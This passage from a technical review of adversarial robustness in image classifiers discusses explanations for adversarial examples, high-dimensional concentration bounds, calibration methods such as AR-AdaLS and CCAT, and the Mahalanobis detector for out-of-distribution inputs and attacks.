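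Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features. A new network trained on these examples cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures. So the relabelling result depends on how the attacker makes the examples, and some adversarial examples may just be mistakes.

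Later work accepts the result but disagrees about what it means. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that the features predict labels on natural data and are not explained by overfitting, and suggests that people may miss them because human vision is less sensitive to fine patterns spread across an image. Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting these features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision.

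*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) criticises earlier accounts, including this one, for not offering a simple explanation that experiments can test. It illustrates its own account with red and blue training points in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet in three dimensions. The decision boundary of a network trained on these points forms hills and dips along the sheet. The short way across such a boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, for both typical and unusual points.

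### Adversarial examples that stay on the data

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, describes a dataset in which an attacker can cause errors without leaving the data. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, and the classifier must identify which one. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3 and notes that one trained network made no errors on 20 million random samples. Gilmer's team still found errors close to typical points when they restricted the attack to the sphere, where all points have the same density.

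In high dimensions, nearly all points on a sphere lie close to any region that covers even a tiny share of it. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, almost all of the surface lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of any equator. Among error sets of a given size, a round cap is the furthest from other points, so it is the best case for the defender. In 3,072 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the unit sphere is on average about 0.04 from a random point. A cap covering one ten-millionth of the sphere is still only about 0.09 away on average, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

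*Adversarial Spheres* proves more generally that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of a sphere is vulnerable to perturbations of order 1/√n. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* says this applies even to an optimal classifier, which is right only if "optimal" means as robust as possible for a given error rate. A classifier that checks whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 makes no errors, so no perturbation that stays on the sphere can fool it.

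Robust classifiers for this dataset can also be learned. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are almost all about √2 apart, so they form one large connected group, while points on the outer sphere are further apart and stay isolated. This gives a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Standard networks, however, become extremely hard to train robustly on this dataset as the dimension grows.

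With real pictures, an attacker can stay close to the data manifold by altering the inputs of a generative model instead of the pixels, so that every candidate is a picture the model could have generated. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues (2019) as finding that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, and conclude that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain them. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly treats a demonstration of adversarial examples in high-density regions as falsifying the hypothesis that they must lie in low-density regions.

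*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* also describes a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues. If a smooth generator makes pictures from Gaussian random inputs, every classifier has adversarial examples. Suppose each input has 100 numbers and the classifier labels 10% of the generator's pictures "cat". Then at least 97.7% of inputs are within a distance of 3.3 of one whose picture is labelled "cat", while two random inputs are about 14 apart.

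However, a change along the manifold can turn one object into another, and a classifier is then correct to change its answer. The theorem applies to every classifier, including a perfect one, so some of its adversarial examples must involve a real change of class. A classifier fooled by an on-manifold attack has made an error only if the true class has stayed the same.

### What concentration theorems assume

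These results rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, any set with half the probability comes close to almost every point. For uniform random noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1, at most a fraction e^(−πε²) lie further than ε from such a set, whatever the number of pixels. At ε = 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, this fraction is less than one in 10,000.

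Shafahi and colleagues, whose proof *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* sets out, turned this into a bound for any classifier, including a perfect one. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the space of possible pictures to a class, and the density of that class never exceeds U. Then a picture from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

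1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For uniform noise, U is 1 and the probability at ε = 1.74 is above 0.9999. This result depends on U staying moderate as the number of pixels grows, so that each class is spread thinly over the whole space.

Natural pictures are much more localised than that. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a volume of at most C·e^(−an), where n is the number of pixel values and a and C are positive constants. Its density inside that volume must then be very high, so U grows exponentially with n. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, and that such a classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

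*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* estimated a by fitting a box around the pictures of each class, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average a was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With a = 0.80 and n = 3,072, U is at least e^2458. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 28, while two random noise pictures are typically only 22.6 apart. These estimates are rough, because the researchers had 300 original photographs per class and had to create at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. But the bound would be useful only if the true a were far lower than estimated.

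Real networks can still be vulnerable when the theorem does not apply. The same researchers trained networks on identical pictures at different resolutions and measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. As resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and over 20 for AI-generated pictures, even for the most robust network at each resolution.

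The higher resolution has 39 times as many pixel values, though, so the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from about 0.9 to 1.2 for the generated pictures. If the distance to the boundary had stayed fixed, as the concentration argument suggests, the change per pixel value would have fallen by a factor of 39. Perturbations become harder to see at higher resolutions, but by less than that argument predicts. The researchers don't settle how much of the effect comes from geometry and how much from the design of the networks.

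### How far a class extends through image space

Salvatore and colleagues, in their preprint of March 2026, measured how widely a network's confident answers extend. They define its perceptual manifold for a class c as all the pictures that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

To sample this set, they start from random noise, repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise p(c | x), and stop once it passes 0.9. They then find the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along their principal directions and compute the participation ratio:

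(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural pictures of one class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and roughly 20 for natural photographs. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the region for a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

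To relate dimension to vulnerability, they model the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(d/6) − R } )²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. Each dimension in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds that much to the squared distance, and the second term covers pictures beyond its edge. With D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

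The model captures the trend better than the size. With radii drawn at random between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3, and the formula gives a squared distance of about 11 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid instead of 50. Even a squared distance of 11 is a length of 3.3, almost twice the length of a full 8/255 perturbation.

On this account, each class extends through image space in almost every direction, and natural pictures form thin strands of perhaps 20 dimensions within it. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find a small pocket of errors in an otherwise reliable region. Ten classes must share the space, but the concentration bound for the cube implies that a region with 10% of the volume is within 1.74 of at least 91% of all possible pictures. This guarantee covers random noise but not photographs, which take up almost none of the volume. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that the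 measured distances from photographs were closely related to those from noise and slightly shorter. If nearly every input is close to every class, a picture doesn't have to be an outlier to be vulnerable, though outliers could still be closer than most.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and those regions were further from random noise, with squared distances of up to about 600. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. One network with 71% robust accuracy had ratios of only 80 for deer and 133 for dogs, and samples from those regions looked like recognisable animals. But a network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can become much more robust while its regions remain very high-dimensional.

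The correlation is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the sampling method links dimension to distance. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a short move reaches 90% confidence, the samples stay close to that noise and keep its high participation ratio. The ratio also cannot measure volume, because many small pockets scattered throughout the space would produce a high ratio too.

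The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Their confidence on test pictures they classify correctly is only about 60–70%, while that of standard networks is often 95% or more. The sampled region for a robust network therefore excludes many ordinary pictures it classifies correctly, which probably explains some of the difference in dimension.

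## Confidence and calibration on easily attacked inputs

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A robust network that is 65% confident in its answers may be more or less trustworthy than a standard network that is 95% confident, depending on how often each is right.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N predictions into K bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

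ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / N) · |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|,

where |Bₖ| is the number of predictions in bin k. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It has a confidence of 0.95 on 60 of them and gets 54 of those right, an accuracy of 0.90. It has a confidence of 0.70 on the other 40 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, because opposite errors in different bins can cancel out in the overall averages but not in the ECE. The ECE can be low even when confidence is uninformative. A classifier that gives every picture a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

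### Ten groups of clean pictures

To test whether networks are overconfident near the decision boundary, Qin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack to measure the Euclidean adversarial distance of every clean test image, then sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups. They tested a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accuracy), a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%).

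The attack was used only to rank the pictures; accuracy, confidence and ECE were measured on the unaltered versions. Accuracy and confidence were both lower in the less robust groups, but accuracy fell further. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on all three datasets. ECE was generally largest among the unrobust pictures and close to zero in the most robust groups.

Qin and colleagues measured the distance from each picture to any change in its predicted label, whether or not that label was correct. Misclassified pictures therefore did not automatically get a distance of zero, so the ranking did not guarantee this result.

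The general trend also held on ImageNet, but the least robust pictures there were relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest this may be due to the larger training set and less overfitting.

They also trained five networks from different random starting weights and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between them. For M networks and N pictures, the variance is

σ² = (1/(M − 1)) · (1/N) · Σₘ Σᵢ (pₘ,ᵢ − p̄ᵢ)²,

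where pₘ,ᵢ is network m's probability for picture i, and p̄ᵢ is the average over the networks. The variance was much higher for unrobust pictures on all three datasets. As with the ensemble disagreement of Carlini and colleagues, this may reflect only closeness to the boundary.

### Softening the labels of unrobust inputs

Qin and colleagues used this finding to design a training method called Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing, or AR-AdaLS. It builds on label smoothing, an older technique for reducing overconfidence. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, which rewards the network for becoming ever more confident. Label smoothing takes a share ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all Z classes:

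softened label = (1 − ε) · ordinary label + ε/Z.

Standard label smoothing uses the same ε for every picture. AR-AdaLS uses a different ε for each level of adversarial distance and adjusts it during training:

1. Sort the training pictures by adversarial distance and split them into ten equal groups. Do the same with a separate validation set.
2. Start with ordinary labels, so the correct class has a probability of 1 in every group.
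3. Train the network on the current labels for one epoch, a full pass through the training data.
4. In each validation group r, measure the network's average confidence and accuracy. Then update the correct-class probability in the matching training group: pᵣ ← pᵣ − α · (confᵣ − accᵣ), where α sets the size of the update.
5. Clip pᵣ so that it stays above 1/Z and does not exceed 1. Divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes, and return to step 3.

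For example, suppose the network has an average confidence of 0.85 on the least robust validation group but an accuracy of only 0.70. With α = 0.05, one update lowers the correct-class probability in the labels from 1 to 1 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.9925. If there are ten classes, each of the other nine gets about 0.00083, and the corresponding ε is about 0.0083. If the network stayed equally overconfident for 20 epochs, the correct-class probability would fall to 0.85. In a robust group where confidence matched accuracy, the labels would not change.

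The validation set is necessary because a network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly and become nearly 100% confident on all of them. For the same reason, Qin and colleagues could not group the training pictures by confidence, but adversarial distance still distinguishes between these pictures.

The distances came from either attacking an ordinary network once, before training the new one, or attacking the new network repeatedly as it learned. Repeated attacks gave a more accurate ranking but took much more computation. Neither method adds computation when the finished network classifies a picture.

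### How much the sorting adds

The table gives the ECE in hundredths, so 2.49 means 0.0249. The corrupted datasets contain test pictures altered by noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. AdaLS is the new method with only one group, so it adjusts every label by the same amount.

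| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 | – | – |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| AdaLS, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

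Only figures in the same column can be compared, because the clean and corrupted results come from different networks. Qin and colleagues also kept updating the distances during training for the clean results but computed them only once for the corrupted ones.

Comparing AdaLS with AR-AdaLS isolates the effect of sorting inputs by adversarial distance. On corrupted CIFAR-10, softening all labels equally reduced the ECE from 16.7 to 9.6, and sorting reduced it further to 6.4. Sorting accounted for about a third of the total improvement, and for a similar share on corrupted ImageNet. On clean CIFAR-100, sorting lowered the ECE by only 0.38, about as much as results varied between training runs.

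Much of the improvement on clean CIFAR-10 also needs no information about individual pictures. Temperature scaling, which treats every picture alike, achieved about 90% of AR-AdaLS's reduction in calibration error. On corrupted CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reached 14.0, while AR-AdaLS reached 14.2 with distances computed once and 13.2 with updated distances. The quality of the ranking therefore matters, because AR-AdaLS can lose its advantage over a much simpler correction when the distances are computed only once.

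Averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks worked about as well as AR-AdaLS on corrupted CIFAR-10 and clearly better on corrupted ImageNet. Qin and colleagues then combined the two by updating the labels based on the ensemble's average predictions. This gave the best results on corrupted data, at 4.4 for CIFAR-10 and 4.0 for ImageNet. But an ensemble trained with standard label smoothing already reached 4.6 on corrupted CIFAR-10, so sorting by adversarial distance may add very little to an ensemble.

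### Near the boundary or poorly represented?

In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues justify AR-AdaLS by closeness to the decision boundary alone, without mentioning outliers. Unrobust inputs need not be outliers for the ten-group result to hold or for the method to succeed.

In the earlier example, two equally common classes lie on a line, with means of −0.5 and +0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The data are densest at the boundary between them. The correct confidence at x is 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). If a network puts the boundary in the right place but makes its raw scores three times too large, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−3|x|)).

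| Input x | Adversarial distance | Density | Correct confidence | Network's confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.241 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.074 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.000008 | 0.993 | above 0.999 | 0.007 |

The network is far more overconfident at 1 than at 5, even though the data are about 30,000 times as dense at 1. Its calibration is worst on fairly typical inputs, because those are close to the boundary in this example. Temperature scaling would fully correct its confidence by dividing its raw scores by three.

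The example suggests another explanation for the ImageNet exception. Exactly at the boundary, even this overconfident network correctly gives each class a probability of 0.5. Overconfidence is greatest a short distance away, so the least robust group could be better calibrated than the next one. It is unclear whether this happened on ImageNet, since a classifier with 1,000 classes can divide its probability in many other ways.

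The results on corrupted pictures don't settle the question either. Networks make many more mistakes on these pictures without becoming correspondingly less confident, so almost any method that lowers confidence should reduce the ECE. Standard label smoothing reduced it by 6.6 on corrupted CIFAR-10 without using any information about which pictures were unrobust. Sorting may have reduced it further because corruption removes details that distinguish the classes, which would move many pictures closer to the boundary. AR-AdaLS would then make the network less confident on those pictures, whether they were rare or common.

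A better test would group the training pictures by a score that involves no attack, such as the C-score of Jiang and colleagues. If poor representation causes the overconfidence, this grouping should work about as well as adversarial distance. Robust outliers would be especially informative, because a network should be overconfident on them if rarity is responsible, but well calibrated if distance from the boundary is.

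### Are robust networks better calibrated?

The ten-group study compares inputs within one network, and its results may not apply to comparisons between networks. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from many inputs, but it also changes the network's confidence everywhere.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary networks of the same architectures. It tests both groups on clean pictures, on a repeated-step gradient attack and on Squares, an attack that makes random changes and needs only the network's outputs. It defines overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the average of 1 minus the confidence on right answers. Ideally, both are zero.

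By this definition, the robust networks were consistently less overconfident on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with clean pictures. The difference was greatest under the gradient attack, where ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the robust networks' confidence still helped to identify mistakes. On clean pictures and under Squares, however, confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both groups. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the robust networks had probably overfitted to the kind of attack used in their training.

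Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. These figures can't be on the same scale as those of Qin and colleagues. Under the usual formula, a network with 91% accuracy that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE of at most 0.09. Grabinski and colleagues give a more general formula that raises each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy to a power before averaging. A large power gives more weight to the worst bins, which may explain the high values.

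A network can be less overconfident in Grabinski and colleagues' sense and still be poorly calibrated. If a robust network has 85% accuracy but an average confidence of 65%, similar to the figure Salvatore and colleagues found for correct answers, it is underconfident and its ECE is at least 0.20, about eight times that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table above. Grabinski and colleagues note that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

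The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary networks had no additional training data, even when their robust counterparts did. Some design changes seemed to affect confidence too. One robust network that shrank its internal image representations in a different way, and another with learnable activation functions, kept high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few networks of each type.

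The case that adversarial training improves calibration looks weaker after a larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated 326 ImageNet models. A comparison of only three pairs of ResNets like those Grabinski and colleagues had used gave a similar result to theirs, with an average ECE of 0.272 for the ordinary networks and 0.088 for the robust ones. But across 11 more varied pairs, adversarial training tended to make calibration worse.

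For the broader comparison, Hesse and colleagues combined the ECE with an error measured separately for each class, which gives much smaller numbers. The combined error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 with adversarial training. This is weak evidence of harm, because the increase was significant only at their loosest threshold, p < 0.2. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. The benefit that Grabinski and colleagues reported on ImageNet may therefore be specific to certain ResNets.

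The amount of training data had a clearer effect. For 16 transformer models, training on a larger version of ImageNet improved calibration but reduced robustness. The combined calibration error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0027, while accuracy under attack, as a fraction of clean accuracy, fell from 0.21 to 0.17. The improvement in calibration fits Qin and colleagues' suggestion that a larger training set reduces overconfidence, though it doesn't show which pictures benefited.

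### Rejecting answers with low confidence

Adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the correct class on every perturbed version of a training picture. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this prepares the network poorly for larger or different perturbations, because a network can't sensibly stay confident in one class however far the input moves from the original picture. Their method, CCAT, teaches the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a system can reject suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them.

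During training, CCAT looks for the perturbation that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The label for the resulting adversarial example is then a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

label = λ(δ) · correct label + (1 − λ(δ)) / K,

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ.

Here ε is the largest perturbation used in training, and ρ controls how quickly the label approaches uniform as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. With ten classes, a perturbation one-tenth of the maximum size gives λ = 0.35 and a correct-class probability of about 0.41. At half the maximum size, λ is about 0.001, so the label is almost uniform. Half of each training batch is clean images with their ordinary labels, which keeps the network confident on clean images.

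AR-AdaLS softens the labels of clean pictures that are easy to attack, while CCAT softens the labels of perturbed pictures by an amount that depends on the size of the perturbation, regardless of whether the original picture was typical or unusual.

Stutz and colleagues prove that confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) can avoid a conflict in adversarial training. In one example, two inputs from different classes are exactly ε apart, and one occurs 90% of the time and the other 10%. Adversarial training pushes the model to give the same confident label at both points, so it misclassifies the rarer input and has an error of 10%. When an attack moves one input onto the other, CCAT trains the model to give both classes equal probability. The clean labels can then still determine the prediction at each point, so CCAT's error is zero.

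They set a confidence threshold that accepted 99% of the clean pictures a network classified correctly, and rejected any input below it. They then measured the error on attacked pictures that passed the threshold. An attacker who knows about the threshold will aim for high confidence, so they included attacks designed to do this. For each picture, they kept the most successful result from seven types of attack with many random restarts.

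The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. All figures except the clean ones use rejection. Training limited perturbations to a max norm of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

| Error on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Max norm 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Max norm 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean norm 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
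| Sum of absolute changes 24 | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |

CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, and neither helped much when the limit on perturbation size doubled. CCAT did better against perturbations measured in other norms. It also rejected all "distal" adversarial examples, which start from random noise instead of a photograph, while the adversarially trained network accepted 75% of them.

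The robust errors for CCAT are probably less exact than those for adversarial training. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, CCAT's error was 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% when all the runs were combined. For adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. Different attack runs evidently exposed different weaknesses in CCAT, so additional attacks could well expose more.

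Despite its name, CCAT did little for calibration on clean pictures. When Qin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.0237, compared with 0.0249 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.0795, worse than the 0.0611 for ordinary training. A network can learn to have low confidence on adversarial examples and still be overconfident on ordinary pictures, including those near the boundary.

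### Larger models under attack

More recent work has studied how attacks affect confidence in models that can recognise classes without training on labelled examples of them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, 24 vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, had a combined calibration error of 0.0337 on clean ImageNet pictures, against 0.0044 for comparable standard models.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked the picture-and-text model CLIP on 16 datasets, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to below 6%, but CLIP's confidence in its answers rose on most of the datasets. On those datasets, a user who relied on CLIP's confidence would tend to trust the attacked pictures more than the clean ones. The result held for three strong attacks.

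High confidence on adversarial examples is a different problem from overconfidence on clean inputs that are easily attacked. A model's confidence on an adversarial example depends on the attack. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary leaves the two leading classes with almost equal probability, but one that keeps increasing the loss can push the image far into the wrong class's region, as Feinman and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggested.

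Lu and colleagues tried to correct this by using information that ordinary class probabilities discard. CLIP compares a picture with a text description of each class and converts the similarities into probabilities. With two classes, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the same probabilities as 0.10 and 0.05, because only the difference between them matters. But the lower pair suggests that neither description fits the picture very well. Lu and colleagues therefore convert each similarity sₖ into an amount of evidence,

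αₖ = exp( (sₖ + 1) / 0.07 ),

and treat the total evidence, α₀, as a sign of how reliable the answer is. For C classes, they measure the uncertainty due to lack of evidence as C/(α₀ + C), which falls as the evidence increases.

Their training method combines adversarial training with a penalty for differences between the evidence for an attacked picture and the evidence for the clean one. It is therefore meant to preserve the original level of certainty, whereas CCAT is meant to remove it. They trained on one dataset and tested on all 16. The resulting model averaged 54.2% accuracy on clean pictures and 30.6% under AutoAttack at 1/255, compared with 43.8% and 28.7% for adversarial training without the penalty. In a separate test with a limit of 2/255, their method also had a lower ECE under attack than the earlier methods they compared it with.

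The extra information about evidence seems to matter. A penalty on differences in class probabilities alone, which ignores the total evidence, gave only 45.1% accuracy on clean pictures and 28.8% under attack. These results concern preserving accuracy and confidence when someone alters a picture. Lu and colleagues did not group clean pictures by adversarial distance, so the results don't show whether CLIP is especially overconfident on those with small distances.

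An attack can also damage calibration without changing the answer. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a network that correctly recognised a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. One perturbation of size 0.03 made the network classify it as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence. Another of the same size left the answer unchanged but reduced the confidence to 2.3%. The second result counts as correct when measuring robust accuracy, although a system that rejects uncertain answers would discard it.

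*CalCErt* (2026) addresses this problem for medical images. It combines measured calibration errors with a mathematical limit on how much a small perturbation can change the network's confidence. This gives an upper bound on miscalibration within each confidence bin, which a guarantee on robust accuracy does not provide. The work is presented as an early step towards certifying calibration under attack.

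Similar problems occur in language models. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not explicitly require calibration on the perturbed inputs. When a model states its confidence in words, its expected calibration error can be high even before an attack, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks increased it further in most cases tested with GPT-4.

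## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and attacks with one score

A classifier trained on handwritten digits has no output for "none of these", so it labels even a letter as a digit, often with high confidence. The letter is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. An OOD detector is designed to flag such inputs so that a system can reject them or refer them to a person.

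If the off-distribution claim is right and adversarial examples also fall outside the data distribution, one detector should catch both them and the letters. Lee, Lee and colleagues wrote in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that they knew of no detector that worked well on both, and they proposed one.

### Four scores and one measure

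A detector gives each input a score and rejects inputs on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Energy is computed from the raw class scores zₖ, before the network turns them into probabilities:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Raw scores of 10 and 5 give the same confidence as raw scores of 3 and −2, about 0.993. But the first pair has an energy of about −10 and the second about −3, and the higher energy suggests that the second input fits neither class well.

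Feature distance is how far an input's hidden-layer activations are from those of the training inputs. Likelihood is the density that a generative model assigns to the input. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out that energy and distance scores are also rough substitutes for density, because they reflect how isolated an input is in feature space.

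Researchers usually compare scores by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input looks more normal than a random OOD input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the OOD inputs tend to look more normal.

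A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice. When Lee and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 pictures from the house numbers in SVHN, the AUROC was 0.899. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector rejected only 32.5% of the house numbers.

Density is the best possible score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs if those inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. The ideal detector ranks inputs by the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_out is the density of OOD inputs and p_in that of ordinary ones. An even spread makes p_out constant, and Järve and colleagues show that ranking by low p_in then gives the highest achievable AUROC. Adversarial examples are not spread evenly, because each lies close to a clean input, so even a perfect density score could be ideal for natural OOD inputs and mediocre for attacks.

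### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues took an already trained network and recorded the activations f(x) in its last hidden layer for every training picture. They computed the mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how activations vary around their class mean. The score for a new input is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

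M(x) is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The distance measures each deviation relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance when it is in the first feature and 100 when it is in the second. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, M(x) ranks inputs by their density under the nearest class.

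The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical appeal, because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of the same form as a standard network's output. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning pictures to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this result as support for the assumption, but the support is fairly weak. Good accuracy only requires the classes to be well separated, while detection depends on the shape of the distribution far from the means.

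Before scoring a picture, they shifted its pixels slightly in the direction that raised M(x), which separated ordinary and OOD inputs better. They also summed the scores from several layers, using weights fitted to examples of the inputs to be detected. Together, the two refinements raised the basic score's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.939 to 0.991.

In their main tests, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each OOD dataset and each attack, so the same method produced many detectors rather than one. They also ran a stricter test in which they tuned the detector only on one-step adversarial examples. The table gives the AUROC for a 34-layer ResNet in both tests.

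| Inputs to detect | CIFAR-10, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-10, tuned on one-step attack | CIFAR-100, tuned on the same kind | CIFAR-100, tuned on one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.982 | 0.823 |
| Repeated-step attack | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.918 | 0.910 |

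For CIFAR-10, a detector tuned on one crude attack also detected pictures of unfamiliar things, which is good evidence that attacks and natural OOD inputs have something in common. For CIFAR-100, the tuning carried over well to other attacks but much less so to natural OOD inputs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 pictures, the share of house numbers rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. This suggests that the layers that best reveal an attack are not always the ones that best reveal an unfamiliar object.

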